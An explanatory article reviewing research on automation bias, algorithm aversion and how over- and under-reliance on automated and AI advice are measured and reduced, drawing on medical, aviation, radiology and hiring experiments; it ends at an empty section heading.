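# Automation bias, algorithm aversion and the disclosure of AI participants in group decisions

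## What are automation bias and algorithm aversion, and how are they measured?

Automation bias is the tendency to use automated advice as a substitute for checking, which produces errors when the advice is wrong or missing. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to rely less on an algorithm's advice than on equally good or worse advice from a human. Both can appear when a person makes a decision with a machine's recommendation, such as when a doctor prescribes with software that raises alerts, a recruiter reads applicants' scores from a program, or a committee asks a chatbot for its view. People should accept the advice when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, but they make both kinds of mistake.

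Research on automation bias grew out of aviation and healthcare, which have long used automated tools, according to *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024), a study of biased hiring software. In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, who studied how people work with machines, distinguished misuse (relying too much on automation) from disuse (relying too little). *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to chatbots. The term "algorithm aversion" goes back to experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues published in 2015.

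### The terms

The usual formal definition of automation bias comes from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, who described automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a rule of thumb, and here the rule is roughly to assume the machine is right. This can lead to two kinds of error. A commission error is following automated advice that is wrong, as when a driver follows a navigation system into a closed road despite a sign at the junction. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it, as when a writer sends a letter with "form" instead of "from" because the spellchecker did not underline it.

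*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured omission and commission errors among 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree. The students prescribed medicines for simulated patients. They made an omission error when they failed to notice a prescribing error and a commission error when they accepted a false alert. Because people also overlook errors without decision support, the students completed some scenarios without it as a baseline. In the simplest scenarios, correct support cut omission errors by 38.3% compared with the baseline. Incorrect support raised them by 33.3%, and only that increase is evidence of automation bias.

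Writers disagree about whether following wrong advice counts as a commission error only if the person had reason to know it was wrong. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines a commission error as following incorrect AI advice "despite possessing contradictory clinical information". By that definition, a layman who accepts a wrong diagnosis he had no means of checking has made a mistake but not a commission error. A broader definition, which includes following wrong advice whatever the person knew, makes errors easier to count because an experimenter can observe what people did more easily than what they were thinking.

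Automation complacency is a related tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. For example, a driver whose lane-keeping assistance has worked well for months starts reading messages at the wheel. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has been generally reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the older experiments, found complacency in both novices and experts and concluded that simple practice does not cure it. The review treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping, with attention central to both. The distinction is still useful because a lapse in monitoring may do no harm on a given day, while automation bias results in a wrong decision.

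A commuter shows algorithm aversion if she gives up on a journey-planning app after one bad estimate and asks a colleague instead, though the colleague's guesses are worse. Algorithm appreciation is the opposite preference, giving advice more weight because it supposedly comes from an algorithm. For example, a homeowner might move her asking price further towards a "computer valuation" than she would towards the same figure from a neighbour.

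Under-reliance, which is easily confused with algorithm aversion, means rejecting correct advice whatever its source. People discount advice from almost everybody, even when it is illogical to do so, as Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) note in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*. A manager who ignores her colleagues as firmly as she ignores the forecasting software under-relies on the software but is not averse to it. Similarly, someone who over-relies on an algorithm by following its wrong answer to a hard question does not necessarily show algorithm appreciation, because they might have followed a wrong human too. An experiment on aversion or appreciation therefore needs the same advice attributed to an algorithm and to a human, while an experiment on over-reliance needs advice that is sometimes wrong. Many experiments have only one of these features.

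### Numerical estimates: weight of advice

Most of the measurements use the judge-advisor system, a procedure from research on human advisers. A participant (the judge) answers a question, sees the advice, and answers again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI and found that 20 used this kind of procedure.

Where the answer is a number, the standard measure is the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a share of the distance available:

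weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone looks at a photograph of a crowd and guesses that it shows 100 people. They are then advised that the number is 160, and they give a final answer of 130. They have moved 30 of the 60 between their first guess and the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person kept their first guess, and a weight of 1 means they adopted the advice. Values above 1 mean they moved past the advice, and negative values mean they moved away from it.

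The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and it becomes unstable when the two are close. For example, a first estimate of 158, advice of 160 and a final answer of 164 give a weight of 3. Bogert and colleagues therefore dropped the cases where the two were equal and discarded any weight above 2. They also took absolute values of both differences, so a person who heard 160 and moved from 100 down to 70 would score 0.5, the same as someone who moved up to 130. (Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down in their appendix, which would turn this 0.5 into 2.) A mean weight of 0.5 can mean that everybody moved halfway to the advice, or that half the people copied it and half ignored it.

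More important, the weight of advice doesn't show whether people were right to move toward the advice. In the first two of the three experiments by Bogert and colleagues, the advice was always the true count, so a weight of 1 was ideal and anything less meant a less accurate estimate. Had the advice been double the true count, a weight of 1 would have been the worst outcome short of overshooting the advice. The measure is useful for comparing advisers, but measuring errors also requires knowing when the advice was right.

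### Right-or-wrong choices: over-reliance and under-reliance

For choices with a correct answer, the over-reliance rate is the share of wrong advice that people follow, and the under-reliance rate is the share of correct advice that people reject.

Suppose an AI advises a group on 100 yes/no cases and is right on 80 of them. The group follows 72 of the 80 right answers and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. Its under-reliance rate is the share of right answers it rejected, 8 of 80 or 10%, and its over-reliance rate is the share of wrong answers it followed, 10 of 20 or 50%. Because the cases are yes/no, rejecting a wrong answer leaves the right one, so the group is correct on 72 + 10 = 82 cases, two more than the AI alone.

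One group can therefore commit both failures, but seeing this requires separate counts for right and wrong advice. The group followed the AI in 82 of 100 cases, and the AI was right in 80, so the group's reliance looks almost perfectly calibrated. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) defines over- and under-reliance at this aggregate level. People over-rely if they follow the AI more often than it is right and under-rely if they follow it less often. By that definition nobody can do both at once, and this group over-relies by two percentage points.

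The same paper also shows that accuracy can vary widely at the same overall follow rate. The example group followed 82 of the AI's answers and overruled 18. Its accuracy could have been anywhere from 62%, if all 18 overruled answers were correct, to 98%, if all 18 were wrong. Overruling 18 answers at random would give about 69% on average. The group reached 82%, so it had some ability to tell good advice from bad, though far from enough to catch most of the errors. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly separates the probability that a person follows a recommendation from the person's ability to tell one situation from another.

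Counting over-reliance and under-reliance separately can change how researchers interpret a result. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised a combined score of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The improvement did not come from catching more errors, since participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The two rates can also move in opposite directions. In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), an AI that played devil's advocate lowered over-reliance and raised under-reliance.

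In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) raise a good objection to the simple rates. A person who "follows" a wrong answer may have given that answer anyway, in which case the advice confirmed the mistake but didn't cause it. They therefore look only at cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice. They measure how often people who were wrong switch to right advice (relative AI reliance), and how often people who were right keep their answer when the advice is wrong (relative self-reliance).

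This changes the numbers a lot. Suppose that the group in the example wrote down its own answers first. On the 80 cases where the AI was right, the group already agreed with it on 60. On the other 20, it switched to the AI's answer 12 times and kept its own 8 times. On the 20 cases where the AI was wrong, the group had made the same mistake on 6 and had the right answer on 14, but gave up the right answer on 4 of those. All the totals above stay the same.

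| Cases in the denominator | Under-reliance | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| All right advice; all wrong advice | 8 of 80 = 10% | 10 of 20 = 50% |
| Right advice that the group first disagreed with; wrong advice that it first disagreed with (Schemmer and colleagues) | 8 of 20 = 40% | 4 of 14 = 29% |
| All first disagreements (Raees and Papangelis) | 8 of 34 = 24% | 4 of 34 = 12% |

On the first line, the group's main problem is over-reliance, and on the other two it is under-reliance. All three are calculated correctly. The first line measures exposure, or how many of the machine's errors get through. An institution can use it to see how many wrong decisions it will issue. The middle line measures persuasion, or how the advice changed people's minds. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies using the simple approach and ten using that of Schemmer and colleagues, so two published rates with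 the same name may not be comparable.

The first-answer method also has drawbacks. Schoeffer and colleagues note that many real decisions include no unaided first judgment, and that people may stick to their first answer, which would make them seem less reliant on the algorithm than they are at work.

Schemmer and colleagues also observed both failures in one group. They asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, 16 reviews each, and chose the reviews so that the AI adviser was wrong on half of them. Of these people, 100 saw the advice without explanations. When they were wrong at first and the advice was right, they took it in only 30% of cases. When they were right at first and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer in 72% of cases and gave it up in 28%. Their accuracy after the advice was 53.9%, slightly below the 55.5% they managed on their own.

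A trust questionnaire would have missed most of this, because trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a customer who does not trust a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best course. In their experiment, participants who saw explanations took correct advice more often than those who did not (39% against 30%, a difference of borderline statistical significance), but average trust in the AI was nearly the same in the two groups, at 4.40 and 4.45 on a seven-point scale. A single average score also cannot show that the same person follows some wrong advice and rejects some correct advice.

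### Groups, and an AI as a member

All these measures assume that advice arrives at a known moment and is either right or wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that this assumption fails in conversation with a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot. Suggestions come over many turns, may be partly right, and can shape how a person frames the question before any recommendation appears. The same is true of meetings between people, but an experimenter can still record each member's private answer before and after the discussion, along with the group's joint answer, and apply the same formulas to them.

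Unlike a person working alone, a group can pool information, so that a fact known to one member corrects the others. Psychologists study this with the hidden-profile task, in which each member knows some facts that the others don't, and the best choice becomes clear only when they combine them. For example, three people might be choosing between two candidates. All three know the same three merits of candidate A. Candidate B has six merits, but each person knows a different two. Everyone therefore starts out preferring A, and the group will discover that B has more merits only if its members share what they know.

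Conformity works against pooling, because a member who sees that the others agree may drop a correct objection. Shared responsibility can too, when each person checks the machine's answer less carefully, assuming somebody else is checking it. The 2010 review of complacency and bias reports that automation bias affects decisions in teams as well as in individuals.

When one member of a group is an AI, disclosure means telling the other members that it is an AI, and concealment means letting it take part without telling them. Two effects can then influence what happens in the group. The label effect is the change caused by what people are told about a participant, with the participant's behaviour held fixed. The behaviour effect is the change caused by how the AI acts, with what people are told held fixed.

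Bogert and colleagues' crowd-counting experiments show both a label effect and a behaviour effect, though with a single adviser and no group discussion. In the first experiment, everyone received the true count as advice. Some participants read that it came from "an algorithm trained on 5000 images", others that it was the average guess of 5,000 other people. The weight of advice was about 0.11 higher for the algorithm, which is a pure label effect because only the wording differed. In the third experiment, half of the advice was 100% too high. Bad advice lowered the weight by about 0.11 when it was attributed to the crowd and by more than 0.14 when it was attributed to an algorithm. Each drop is a behaviour effect, since the label stayed the same and the quality of the advice changed. The drops differ in size, so the label altered how severely people treated bad advice, and the two effects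 are not simply additive.

Comparisons outside the laboratory usually mix the two. Suppose a company adds an openly announced AI to some of its committees, and those committees choose worse than the all-human ones. The members may have discounted sound contributions because they came from a machine, or they may have believed poor ones. Changing the announcement might stop the discounting, but it would not improve the AI's contributions.

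## How often do people follow automated advice that is wrong?

Across experiments, people make the mistake that wrong automated advice suggests in between zero and almost nine in ten cases. An average would mean little because the experiments differ in their tasks, how often the system errs and what the researchers counted. Comparing people who got the wrong advice with people who got none is more informative, because some would have made the same mistake without it.

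Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt made this comparison for medical decisions in their systematic review *Automation bias* (published online in 2011 and in print in 2012). Kate Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation bias and prescribing decision support* (2012), describes the review in more detail. Between September 2009 and January 2010 she searched five databases of medical, psychological and engineering research for papers in English, combining terms for automation and decision support with terms for human behaviour and error. The search found 13,821 papers, of which she read 119 in full and kept 74, most of them from healthcare and aviation. She excluded studies of group decisions, so the review covers only individuals.

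Some of the 74 papers measured how often people gave up a right answer after consulting the system, and others measured the share of wrong advice that people followed. Others compared people's accuracy with and without a faulty system, or showed only that people's accuracy fell as the system's accuracy fell. Few papers stated how often the system was right, though this probably affects how readily people follow it.

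### The pooled estimate

Goddard combined only the four studies with the highest quality scores and the most similar methods. In three of them (Hillson et al., 1995; Tsai et al., 2003; Southern et al., 2009), participants read electrocardiograms (ECGs, tracings of the heart's electrical activity) with or without a wrong computer interpretation. In the fourth (Sowan et al., 2006), nurses looked for errors in the drug infusions of simulated child patients, working from either computer-generated or handwritten orders.

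| Study | Wrong decisions with the computer | Wrong decisions without it | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillson | 55 of 63 (87%) | 40 of 57 (70%) | 1.24 |
| Tsai | 93 of 180 (52%) | 78 of 180 (43%) | 1.19 |
| Southern | 45 of 112 (40%) | 25 of 98 (26%) | 1.57 |
| Sowan | 38 of 72 (53%) | 29 of 72 (40%) | 1.31 |
| All four | 231 of 427 (54%) | 172 of 407 (42%) | 1.26 |

Wrong advice made a wrong decision 26% more likely (pooled risk ratio 1.26, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44). The 26% is a relative increase, not the share of wrong advice that people followed. People made the wrong decision in 54% of cases with the wrong advice and 42% without it, so the advice accounts for about 12 extra mistakes per 100 cases. The tasks were hard, and most of the people whose decisions matched the wrong advice would have been wrong anyway.

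Some of the extra mistakes would have been serious for a patient. In the Southern study, 17 of the 56 junior doctors who saw a wrong computer reading recommended an urgent procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 5 of the 49 who did not see it.

The estimate is fragile, though. Two of the four studies, Tsai and Sowan, found increases that chance could explain. The statistical test found no sign that the four disagreed, but it had little chance of detecting disagreement among so few studies. Goddard also describes the four as papers in which wrong advice lowered accuracy. If she would have left out a similar study that found no drop, 26% is too high. Four studies are also too few to check for publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often.

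### Right answers changed to wrong ones

Goddard thought the clearest sign of automation bias was what she calls a "negative consultation", in which a person has the right answer, consults the system and switches to a wrong one. Four studies reported this happening in 6% to 11% of cases.

The same studies also found that consulting the system helped on balance. In Friedman's 1999 study, doctors gained the correct diagnosis in 12% of cases and lost it in 6%. Westbrook and colleagues (2005) found that clinicians' correct answers rose from 29% to 50% after they used an online information system, although they replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 7% of cases. They must therefore have gone from wrong to right in about 28% of cases, and lost about a quarter of the answers they had right at the start (7 out of 29).

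These rates are shares of all cases, including those where the system's advice was good. The rate at which people abandon a right answer after wrong advice must therefore be higher than 6% to 11%, but we can't calculate it without knowing how often the advice was wrong. The studies also had no control group to show how often people abandon a right answer just because they think again, so Goddard left these results out of the pooled estimate.

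### How mixed the studies were

Outside these two small sets of studies, results differ even on which type of error is more common. In a 1997 aviation experiment by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, people missed 55% of the problems that the automation failed to report, but never followed a wrong instruction. Two studies by Linda Skitka and colleagues instead found more commission errors (following wrong advice) than omission errors (missing problems the automation didn't report).

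Studies of computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious spots on medical scans, also had mixed results. In four of them, an inaccurate system made readers worse at finding disease and at clearing healthy patients. In four others, readers with the software caught more disease but raised more false alarms. Three studies reported no automation bias, although the system had made errors that people could have followed. Goddard still concluded that automation bias is a fairly robust effect across fields. The effect does seem to exist, but the evidence doesn't support a general rate for how often people follow wrong advice.

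### Attention and reliable systems

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, gives the most developed explanation, which is based on attention. In their account, people check a machine less because checking takes attention they could spend on other tasks, and the person, the situation and the system together determine how strong complacency and automation bias are.

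The rare errors of a reliable system are harder to catch, partly because checking it usually seems like wasted effort. After finding many times that the system was right, people check less often, so they probably aren't looking when it makes an error.

Suppose a clerk uses software to approve 1,000 invoices a month. If the software gets 100 of them wrong, she learns to check half of its decisions, and 50 errors get through. After an upgrade it gets only 10 wrong, she checks one decision in ten, and 9 errors get through. Far fewer errors now get through, but the clerk catches only a tenth of the software's errors instead of half. An experiment that reported only her catch rate would make the better software look worse.

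Several experiments in Goddard's review fit this account. People made more complacency errors with systems that were highly but not perfectly reliable, and some performed better with a less reliable system because they watched it more closely. A 2007 aviation study found that people grew wary and stopped making these errors when a system was less than about 70% reliable. Another study found that people who knew a system well were worse at monitoring it.

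People seem able to have the contradicting evidence in front of them and still not weigh it, so looking away doesn't fully explain why they follow wrong advice. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* cites experiments in which people followed wrong advice after looking at all the information they needed to reject it, an effect called "looking but not seeing". Similarly, a 1997 study found that moving the monitoring task from the edge of the screen to the centre did not make people less complacent.

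### Trust, confidence, experience and workload

Goddard's review found that trust was possibly the strongest influence on over-reliance. It includes John Lee and Neville Moray's theory that people use a machine when they trust it more than they trust themselves. A 2005 study fits this theory: physicians were more likely to accept a system's advice when they were less sure of their own diagnosis. An unsure person often has good reason to take advice, but this goes wrong when their trust doesn't match the system's reliability.

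Experience affected reliance in eight of the papers, but not always in the same direction. People new to a task were generally more likely to follow the system's wrong advice, but they also tended to gain most from using it. Withholding decision support from junior staff to protect them from automation bias could therefore easily make their decisions worse.

Heavy workloads, complex tasks and time pressure mostly increased reliance, which is what the attention account predicts. There was an exception here too. In a 2007 study, people performed better on harder trials, apparently because the difficulty made them inspect the data more closely. (The review's findings on remedies, such as training and accountability, were also mixed.)

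In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed the evidence on task complexity and found automation bias in single tasks as well, contrary to the common view that it needs several competing tasks. These single tasks typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and advice that was hard to verify. For example, a doctor with one patient and no distractions might accept a wrong diagnosis because checking it would mean working through the whole case again. Lyell and Coiera suggest that mental load, rather than multitasking itself, causes the bias. They also note that few studies tested whether the bias was statistically significant against a control condition.

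Lyell, Coiera and colleagues did not find the expected effect of complexity in their experiment on medical students' prescribing, published the same year. The simple scenarios contained six pieces of information and three medicines, and the complex ones contained seventeen pieces and eight medicines. When the alert system failed to flag a dangerous prescription, students missed it in 79% of the simple scenarios and 75% of the complex ones. Interrupting the students made no significant difference either.

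This may not be strong evidence against the review. Without alerts, the students missed the dangerous prescription in 46% of the simple scenarios and 48% of the complex ones. The extra information barely made the task harder, so the experiment was a weak test of whether harder tasks increase automation bias.

### Pilots and prescribers

Wrong advice had a much larger effect in some experiments than in Goddard's pooled estimate. In 1992 Mosier and colleagues tested pilots in a simulated engine fire, in which an automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Although the cockpit indicators contradicted this advice, 75% of the pilots using the automated checklist followed it, while 25% of those using a traditional checklist made the same error. The automated checklist tripled the error rate and added 50 errors per 100 pilots, compared with about 12 per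 100 decisions in the four medical studies.

The prescribing experiment shows one reason these figures vary so much. A risk ratio depends heavily on how often people make the same mistake without the machine. Students withheld a safe medicine in 64% of scenarios when the system raised a false alert about it, but in only 7% without alerts, so the false alert multiplied the error rate by about nine. Dangerous prescriptions were hard to spot, and students missed 49% of them without alerts and 78% when the system failed to raise one, an increase of just over half. The ECG readings in Goddard's estimate were also hard enough that people often got them wrong alone.

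The students had read that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check them against a drug reference in the same program.

### Radiologists and AI

Most of the studies above used older decision aids. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. They assigned each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps decide follow-up care. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

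| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the experts got only 45.5% of the wrongly labelled images right. That figure is rough because the expert group had only five people. Thomas Dratsch, the lead author, called the experts' result surprising in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, which publishes the journal.

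The fall from about 80% to 20% doesn't measure how much wrong advice lowered accuracy, because all the radiologists had suggestions for every image and their unaided accuracy on the same images is unknown. It could well have been below 80%, since correct suggestions help too. The inexperienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions at most 80% of the time, because BI-RADS has several categories and some may have rejected the suggestion and chosen another wrong one.

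The table also shows that radiologists rejected good advice. The system was right on 28 of the 40 images, or 70%, compared with about 62% for the inexperienced group and about 71% for the very experienced group. The inexperienced group would have done better by copying every suggestion, because it overruled about a fifth of the correct ones and caught only a fifth of the wrong ones.

A smaller study by Yan Chen and colleagues, published in *Radiology* in July 2026, used a real commercial AI tool and included unaided readings. Ten readers interpreted mammograms alone and then again with the AI six weeks later, according to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the median reader's detection rate fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI. These misses are omission errors, and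 they are better evidence of harm than the Dratsch figures because the readers are compared with their own unaided performance.

Chen and colleagues measured attention directly with eye-tracking cameras. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers fixed their gaze slightly less often (0.44 times a second against 0.47) and for slightly less time (0.54 seconds against 0.56). This supports the attention account, but the differences are small next to the 32-point fall in detection. Either gaze dropped more at the exact spot of the cancer than the averages show, or readers looked at the cancer and dismissed it.

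The AI's false alarms did no such harm. On the 14 healthy mammograms that it wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared 39% with the AI and only 21% without it. This may be because the tool marked even regions that scored only 10 out of 100 for suspicion. In one healthy case, six of the ten readers flagged something suspicious when working alone, but only two did after seeing marks with scores of 35 and 10. They may have taken the low scores as reassurance. If so, marks that the researchers counted as wrong advice were fairly good advice for the readers.

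### Physicians and language models

There is less evidence on how often clinicians follow language models when they are wrong. These models give advice in fluent text, often with reasons attached. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a trial in which wrong advice from a model misled physicians even though they had trained in AI literacy. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias when a state-of-the-art model was wrong. These findings show that the problem extends to language models, but neither review gives a rate.

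Other evidence is also imprecise. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians first answered alone and then saw a model's answer. When the model's answer was biased, the physicians' answers often stayed the same or got worse. The odds ratio was about 46, with a confidence interval from 6 to 5,868, so the direction of the effect is clear but its size is very uncertain. Showing the physicians the model's chain of reasoning did not reduce the effect.

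*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals. Wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they were without AI, while correct advice reportedly made an accurate decision ten times as probable. The tenfold figure presumably refers to odds, since a probability above 10% cannot grow tenfold. The net effect in practice depends on how often the advice is right.

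Physicians also ignore language models that are right. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%, so the physicians would have done much better by deferring to it.

### Artificial errors and ordinary work

Experimenters have to make the machine wrong often enough to measure how people respond, so they use higher error rates than most hospitals would accept in a system they were buying. In the Dratsch experiment, 30% of the suggestions after the practice set were wrong. Chen's test set contained 28 AI errors among 60 cases. In the prescribing experiment, the alerts were faulty in half of the scenarios that had them.

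High error rates increase the number of bad decisions. If people follow 80% of wrong advice and 30% of the advice is wrong, then 24% of all their decisions go wrong because they followed it. If only 2% of the advice is wrong, the figure falls to 1.6%. An experiment can measure how often people follow wrong advice, but estimating the harm from a real system also requires that system's error rate.

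The over-reliance rate may also change, though the direction isn't clear. Participants who see an error every few minutes may become suspicious, which would make the experiment understate how readily people follow a system that errs once a month. But they may also take less care with simulated patients than with real ones, which would make the experiment overstate it.

Planted errors also differ from a machine's own errors. An experimenter can attach a wrong label to an image that any real AI would get right. A reader might easily reject that label, or might be misled on a case they would otherwise have got right. Real systems often fail on hard cases, where people also fail, but they can also make mistakes that no person would. In one of the studies that found no automation bias, the software marked false targets unlike those that human observers tended to pick out, so people easily dismissed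 them.

Breast screening illustrates how practice can differ from test sets. Sánchez reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76). That rate should have risen if readers had overlooked many extra cancers because the AI had missed them. Some readers may still have followed the AI's mistakes, but the extra cancers it helped them find more than made up for any they missed as a result.

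Few studies have measured the over-reliance rate in ordinary work. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites one in which computers wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from patients' ECGs. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in about a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drug treatment. A quarter is well below the 54% in Goddard's pooled studies. However, without a group of clinicians who read the same ECGs unaided, it is unclear how many of these mistakes the computer caused.

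## What reduces over-reliance on automated advice?

Goddard concluded in her review that people rely on a system more appropriately if they have training and must answer for their decisions. She also thought designers could help by updating the system's stated confidence with each piece of advice, making the advice less prominent, and offering information instead of commands. Most of these conclusions rest on one or two studies, some of which contradict others in the review. Later experiments have retested several of these remedies and added another, making people answer before they see the advice.

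### Training and warnings

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether knowing about automation bias helps people guard against it. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) describes a flight-simulation study in which the researchers explained the bias to some participants and encouraged them to check the system. These participants did better than a control group and better than people who only received prompts to check. Goddard cites a 2001 study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues which implied that training made no difference to automation bias. Goddard found clearer evidence that training reduces complacency. This difference would make sense if training mainly reminds people to look, because a reminder can't do much for someone who looks at the contradicting evidence and accepts the advice anyway.

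Kupfer and colleagues ran an experiment on hiring. Their 93 participants, most of them psychology students, played personnel staff and chose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. The researchers planted three errors per job in the dashboard that scored the applicants. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it did not recognise an academic title.

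The control group read only an explanation of how the dashboard worked. The warned group also read that similar systems can make errors and that participants should check all the relevant information before deciding. The responsibility group read that data-protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that the decision was theirs, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

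| | Control group (28) | Warned group (33) | Responsibility group (32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detail pages opened, second job | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Correct applicants out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Correct applicants out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Own rating of the decisions (1 to 5) | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

The warning made people check more. For the first job, the warned group opened nearly twice as many detail pages as the control group, a statistically significant difference. The warned group thought they had decided better, but they did not choose significantly better applicants for either job.

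The task may have been too easy to show an improvement, since the control group already assessed more than four in five applicants correctly. Some of the extra checking was also misdirected. For the second job, the only significant increase was in reading transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot, but the planted errors were visible only in the applicants' profiles. The warning told people to check everything but not what kind of error to expect.

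Across all participants, those who opened more profile pages chose better applicants, but the warning increased checking without improving the choices. Some of the correlation may arise because careful people both check more and judge better.

### Practice with system failures

Kupfer and colleagues cite several experiments with simulated industrial processes in which participants trained with a system that made errors later relied on it less and checked it more. Watching a system fail may make people take the possibility of failure more seriously than reading about it does.

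Kupfer and colleagues suggest programming deliberate errors into a system that people use in their ordinary work and pointing them out when people miss them. For example, an invoice program that makes 10 real errors in every 1,000 invoices could add 40 fake ones and tell the clerk whenever she approved one. She would then meet an error about once in every 20 invoices instead of once in every 100, so checking would seem more worthwhile. Goddard's review offers some support, since people monitored a system more vigilantly when its reliability varied than when it stayed constant.

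The practice experiments mostly show that people became more cautious in general. It would be more useful to know whether they became better at telling right advice from wrong, because a clerk who has seen many fake errors might also start rejecting correct results.

### Accountability

People who share a task with a machine may feel that the machine is partly responsible, and so put in less effort. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility when it happens between people. If it explains automation bias, holding people accountable for their decisions should restore their effort.

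Goddard found two studies in which accountability made people more vigilant and reduced automation bias, and one in which it did not. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed or gave misleading cues. Making some pilots more accountable for their performance than others had no significant effect on how well they did. But pilots who said they felt accountable were significantly more likely to double-check the automation against other instruments, and they made fewer errors. The negative study Goddard found may be an earlier report of the same experiment, so the two shouldn't count as independent evidence.

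That second finding is only a correlation. The researchers chose, at random or by design, which pilots to hold accountable, but they couldn't choose which pilots would feel accountable. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, in which case making a careless pilot feel accountable might change nothing. Or pilots who noticed that they had been checking a lot may have described themselves as accountable for that reason. The researchers also found the pattern in a post hoc analysis, after the planned comparison had shown nothing, so it is more likely to be due to chance.

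The null result for imposed accountability is also inconclusive, because professional pilots already answer for their flying and an experimenter may not be able to add much accountability. Kupfer and colleagues make a similar point about experiments in general, where participants expect the researchers to evaluate them regardless of the instructions.

In the hiring experiment, the responsibility group reported a stronger sense of responsibility than the control group (3.50 against 2.64 on a five-point scale) but did no more checking. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that accountability improves performance when people answer for how they decide rather than for the outcome. This explanation fits their experiment poorly, because they had told the responsibility group to expect questions about their reasoning.

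Asking people to explain their decisions afterwards has another weakness. The pilots tended to "remember" cues they had expected to see but that were not there. An employee could therefore honestly describe checks she never made, misleading a manager who judges her diligence by her account.

### Confidence, and how the system presents its advice

A single reliability figure for a system shows how often to expect errors but not which advice is likely to be wrong. In a 2006 study that Goddard cites, people relied on a system more appropriately when it gave an updated confidence level with each piece of advice than when it gave one fixed overall level.

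Suppose a fraud filter is right about 90% of payments. If it is right 99% of the time on half of them and 81% of the time on the other half, then 95% of its errors are in the second half. A bank clerk who sees a separate figure for each half can spend her time on the second, while one who sees only "90%" has to check everything or pick at random. This works only if the filter's confidence is accurate, because high confidence in its worst mistakes would steer her away from them.

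The position and wording of advice can also affect over-reliance. Goddard cites a 2003 study in which people were more likely to change their decisions to match wrong advice when the screen displayed it prominently. A 2001 study found that imperfect automation caused less bias when it only reported a problem than when it told the user what to do about it. Commands remove a step from the decision, which people may welcome under time pressure.

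Goddard cites another 2001 study in which too much on-screen detail made people less cautious. Kupfer and colleagues tested whether summarising too much would discourage checking. Half of their participants saw a single percentage score for each applicant, and the other half saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. The two groups opened similar numbers of further pages and chose similar numbers of correct applicants.

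### Explanations

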